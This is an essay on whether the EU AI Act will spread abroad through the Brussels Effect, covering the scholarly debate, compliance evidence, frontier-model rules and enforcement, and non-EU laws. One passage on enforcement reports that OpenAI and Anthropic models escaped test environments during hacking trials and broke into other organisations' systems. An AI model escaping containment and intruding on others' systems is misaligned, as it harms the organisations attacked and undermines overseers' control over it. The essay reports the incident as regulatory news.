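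They were more confident that improving the rules was worthwhile, and expected it to be worth more than efforts to spread them. People could do this work during the negotiations or afterwards in the European standards bodies, which would turn the Act's general requirements into detailed technical standards.

The report extended the argument to California. If the state adopted EU-inspired rules, those rules would cover a larger share of the market, more American companies would follow them everywhere, and a federal version would become more likely. This could make California a good place to work on AI policy, as long as states did not adopt rules that conflicted with each other's or with the EU's.

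A reader who was writing a paper on the subject replied that California would matter even more because so much leading AI research happens there. Another participant doubted this, since companies could easily train their models in data centres outside the state, and only about one in twelve of Google's American data centres was in California. The reader had already accepted that a rule limited to systems produced in California would fail, and that the state's influence depends on factors such as the size of its market. This seems right, because companies could avoid a rule on training within the state by training in Nevada, but that would not exempt them from a rule on what they sell to Californians. The reader still thought that a law from the home of the AI industry would send a strong signal. Both were interested in regulating data instead, and the other participant suggested that Californians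 might be able to complain about risky models trained on data they had produced.

### The debate about Europe in AI safety circles

People concerned about AI risk were discussing Europe before GovAI's report. Stefan Torges wrote *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, which describes both kinds of Brussels Effect, before the UK left the EU. But Torges thought the general reasons for working on Europe were "fairly weak", and that the best case for it depended on a person's circumstances. For instance, many US government jobs are closed to foreigners.

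Torges also pointed out that EU rules could matter without spreading, because complying in Europe alone might slow a company's AI development. The third claim in the authors' argument therefore makes EU work more valuable but is not strictly necessary. He also asked how often governments copy EU rules outside privacy law. The cases Siegmann and Anderljung collected on product liability, chemicals and product safety partly answer that question.

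Nicolas Moës's *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022) lists the Brussels Effect first among its arguments for working on EU policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Moës cited the GovAI report before it came out and wrote that its preliminary answer "seems to be yes". The published answer was more qualified, applying only to parts of the draft.

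Moës believed that the EU was relevant but tried to make the opposing arguments as strong as possible. One is that EU rules would slow American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which earn less in Europe, and so might help China develop AGI first. The report gives this some support, because Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was less likely to reach China, whose dominant technology companies mostly do not operate abroad. They say less about other objections in the list, such as that a military project might develop AGI beyond the reach of EU law, or that AGI might arrive within about five years, before the law had much effect on industry.

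One commenter on the essay doubted that the EU could act fast enough in a crisis. Moës agreed that this mattered and drafted it as a further argument against. If governments had only three to six months to respond, the American president's executive powers would give the United States a considerable advantage. Moës hoped that a regulator with long experience of auditing AI companies would be in place by then, and thought the EU was better at building such institutions.

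Some writers in this community saw the spread of EU rules as a danger as well as an opportunity. *European Union AI development and governance partnerships* concludes that if industry lobbying left the EU with an approach that was bad for AGI safety, it would be useful to stop that approach from spreading. This fits the GovAI report's view that the quality of the rules matters more than their reach. Another post, *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, criticizes earlier writing for mostly discussing the Brussels Effect and neglecting other reasons why the EU might matter, though its author thought the EU was probably already getting enough attention.

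People in these circles seem to have disputed the report very little. They disagree mainly about how much Europe matters for advanced AI and whether their time would be better spent elsewhere, and the report was not meant to settle either question. Recruiting has continued, and in February 2026 a new post, *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, linked to the essay by Moës. Chiara works at Talos, which trains people for careers in European AI policy. In *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, Chiara argues for a stronger European AI policy community, partly because of the EU's market power and regulatory expertise. Both are among the conditions for a de facto effect, but they do not show that companies would find it cheaper to offer one product worldwide than two versions.

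*The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, deals with the Act's requirements for general-purpose AI. It concludes that large American companies will probably stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even in the US. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected compliance in the US only for some general-purpose models, and mainly if complying required changes early in training.

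## The case for a limited effect, and the evidence since 2022

Alex Engler had argued for a smaller effect in a Brookings article two months before the GovAI report came out. Engler accepts the theory but thinks it describes factories better than software. A company that makes hiring software, for example, may already build a separate model for each job and language. It might keep the same logs everywhere, because it only has to build the logging tool once, but it would have little reason to pay for human oversight or careful data cleaning in countries where no regulator checks.

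Engler did expect the rules for AI in regulated products to spread, but he expected foreign companies and governments to help shape them. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards bodies, which have close ties to international bodies where those companies and governments have a say. Engler also expected most websites to adopt the chatbot disclosure worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung note that this goes further than their forecast.

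Engler and Anderljung debated the question in November 2022 at an online event run by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. In the transcript, *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*, Anderljung suggests that they may agree on everything except how to summarise it. He was nearly right, since both expected an effect for product-safety goods and for international platforms such as LinkedIn. When Anderljung gave medical devices as a likely case, Engler replied that American manufacturers already help to shape European standards, so whether the EU is setting the rules is partly a matter of definition.

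Engler and Anderljung disagreed about general-purpose models. Engler called the Council's plan for them "deeply confused" and wanted most duties to fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose. Anderljung thought such models might come to resemble utilities, whose security failures would harm everyone who builds on them.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, agree that the effect will be limited, but worry that it will spread the Act's weaknesses in protecting rights. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works better for the danger from a faulty lift than for violations of the right to equal treatment, or for many small intrusions that add up. If companies take compliance as proof that they have respected rights, or if other countries copy the Act with its gaps, the EU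 will have spread its legal text at the expense of its values. Siegmann and Anderljung also worried that mistakes would be copied.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, challenges the theory itself. Crum prefers "experimentalist governance", in which the EU is one of several governments that face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow selectively. Crum argues that companies can easily vary AI products by country, because customers can swap one model for another, and intermediaries tailor models to local needs. Crum also argues that the Act leaves too much to later standards and codes for other governments to copy it whole.

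The argument about copying seems stronger than the one about products. Even if customers can easily switch models, training two still costs a developer just as much. And Crum's examples of products that are easy to vary include medical technology, which Engler and Anderljung both thought would be expensive to vary.

### One product or two

Most of this argument depended on the rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody can yet check whether makers of medical devices or hiring software will sell their EU-compliant versions worldwide.

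The broadest evidence so far comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies' own disclosures worldwide, which Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47% are headquartered outside the EU, and American companies are the largest national group among them. The foundation calls this a Brussels Effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based".

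Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. That makes about 200 companies, of which roughly 100, or 3% of the sample, are based outside the EU. The Act applies to whatever the non-EU companies sell in Europe, so they may be legally obliged to follow it, although Hajdari writes that they are not. A company can also cite the Act in a policy document without changing its products. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, which fits Engler's guess that companies would be slow to adopt the expensive practices.

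*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. It concedes that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

Several AI companies have kept products out of Europe for a time. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than elsewhere, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, then released it there the following spring. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and complained of unpredictable regulation. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about whether the GDPR allowed it to train on people's data.

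These cases show that large technology companies will give up European sales for months while they sell a product elsewhere. Framing the decision as a choice between one product worldwide and a separate version for the EU leaves out this option, though Siegmann and Anderljung mentioned delayed launches as a risk. The cases provide little evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

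Disclosure rules may offer an earlier test of the Brussels Effect. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and people who publish deepfakes to label them. AI-generated content must also carry a mark that software can detect, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add one. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed a code of practice on marking such content. OpenAI uses two marking systems and has extended them to audio.

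A signature does not show where a company applies the marks. Still, a developer might find them harder to confine to Europe than a line of text on a website, because a clip made in Texas can easily end up in France.

### The rules for frontier developers

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review.

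According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to a separate set of answers from the Commission. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a count of 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the higher threshold. Seven are American and one is European.

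Almada and Radu thought these rules were among the most likely to spread. Developers have little room to contest being placed in the systemic-risk category, whereas providers of high-risk systems can sometimes declare their own systems exempt. Many smaller companies also build on a few large models, and they cannot make a European version of a model they do not control.

But the duties don't fit neatly into the choice between one product and two. When a developer sells the same model in Europe and Texas, testing it for dangerous abilities before the European release covers both markets, and so does protecting it from theft. Sending documentation to the AI Office, however, changes nothing for the Texan customer. If testing exposes a problem that a filter can fix, the developer can still fork the product late, by adding the filter only in Europe.

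Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Experts drafted the code with input from companies and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all providers, and its chapter on safety and security covers those whose models pose systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to write a framework for managing severe risks and to report to the AI Office on each model.

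OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, and providers can comply in another way, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* points out.

The main American developers had safety frameworks before the EU required any. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. The EU's requirements took effect more than a year later. Early on, then, the influence probably ran mostly from the companies to Brussels. Crum expected this, since the companies that helped write the code would bring their experience from other markets.

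The Act may still make these promises harder to drop, because the AI Office can now demand evidence that a company is keeping them. This effect will be difficult to separate from other pressures. California began requiring similar documents in January 2026, so a developer that revises its framework now may be responding to either law or to neither.

Compliance looks weaker where the Act requires something that developers were not already doing voluntarily. Tech Policy Press's *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* accuses them of evading the duty to summarise their training data. A full summary would be useful far beyond Europe because anyone could read it.

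The Commission could not punish breaches of these rules until 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff as enforcement began.

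On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and says the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

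In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments during trials of their hacking abilities and broken into other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post, Gao reports.

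Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December and could open formal proceedings before the end of the month.

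An order to contain AI agents more securely could change how OpenAI runs its tests in California. That change would come from the Act's direct legal force, which Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes from the other "Brussels effects".

### Laws outside the EU

Few governments have followed the EU so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from an American think tank, finds the closest imitation in Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's but little capacity to enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand have all preferred lighter approaches. New Zealand's choice is notable because Siegmann and Anderljung had used it as an example of a country that adopts EU product rules for the sake of trade. Norway is adopting the whole Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts most single-market law anyway.

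South Korea's AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, shares the EU AI Act's language of risk and transparency. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review with a ministry, but they don't need an outside audit or extensive technical documentation before launch. The law bans no AI practices outright, and its largest fine is ₩30 million, or about €21,000. By the test that Greenleaf applied to privacy laws, the shared language is weak evidence of copying, because the Korean law lacks the AI Act's most distinctive parts.

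Brazil offers better evidence. Legislators there named the EU as an inspiration for their 2021 bill, and a 2023 bill sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does. Industry lobbying weakened some of the 2023 bill's high-risk provisions before the Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Canada's comparable bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

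Among the American states, Colorado came closest to adopting a law like the EU's AI Act. Its 2024 law puts duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The terms resemble the EU's, but the law deals only with discrimination, and it names an American and an ISO standard for risk management. This looks like partial borrowing at most. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued about narrowing it.

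California's law on frontier AI has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, much like the EU's code of practice. But a Californian bill had proposed written safety protocols in February 2024, well before the EU's code existed, and the governor vetoed it that September. Both the bill and the later law cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, rather than the EU's 10²⁵. California's law may resemble the EU's code because both drew on the same company frameworks.

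The US federal government has moved away from the EU, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and there is still no general federal AI law. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, although MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that a president cannot override such laws outright. The order still makes it less likely that state laws will lead to an EU-like federal law.

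The EU has also tried to spread its approach by treaty. Almada and Radu report that in November 2022 the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate a Council of Europe convention on AI and to keep it compatible with the AI Act. Switzerland, which has rejected an AI Act of its own, plans to adopt the convention by changing existing laws. Some EU influence may therefore reach Switzerland indirectly, though a 2023 draft of the convention relied much more on general principles than the Act does.

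### Delays in Brussels and pressure from Washington

The EU has meanwhile been changing the AI Act, the law that others were expected to copy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify several digital laws. Legislators then split off the part on AI and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before the high-risk rules began to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendments came into force, six days before the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

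The amendments loosened parts of the Act but also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and it began to apply in December 2026. National authorities are behind schedule as well. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was.

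The EU passed only one of its two planned laws on liability. In September 2022, a month after the GovAI report, the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. The law that passed was a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Other countries copied the original directive, so they may find the revision easier to copy than the AI Act.

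American pressure is one reason for the EU's hesitation. After Trump's re-election, the US government took up its technology companies' complaints about EU digital rules. Crum writes that this pressure, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. American companies have asked Washington to help them resist the EU more often than they have lobbied for similar rules at home, which Bradford had expected them to do.

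Nagrath, writing for a Washington think tank that opposes much EU technology regulation, repeats the objection that the Act burdens American companies far more than Chinese ones, and also objects that the EU bases fines on a company's total revenue. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose AI would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue. A fine that large gives Microsoft equally strong reasons to comply in Europe and to lobby for weaker rules there.
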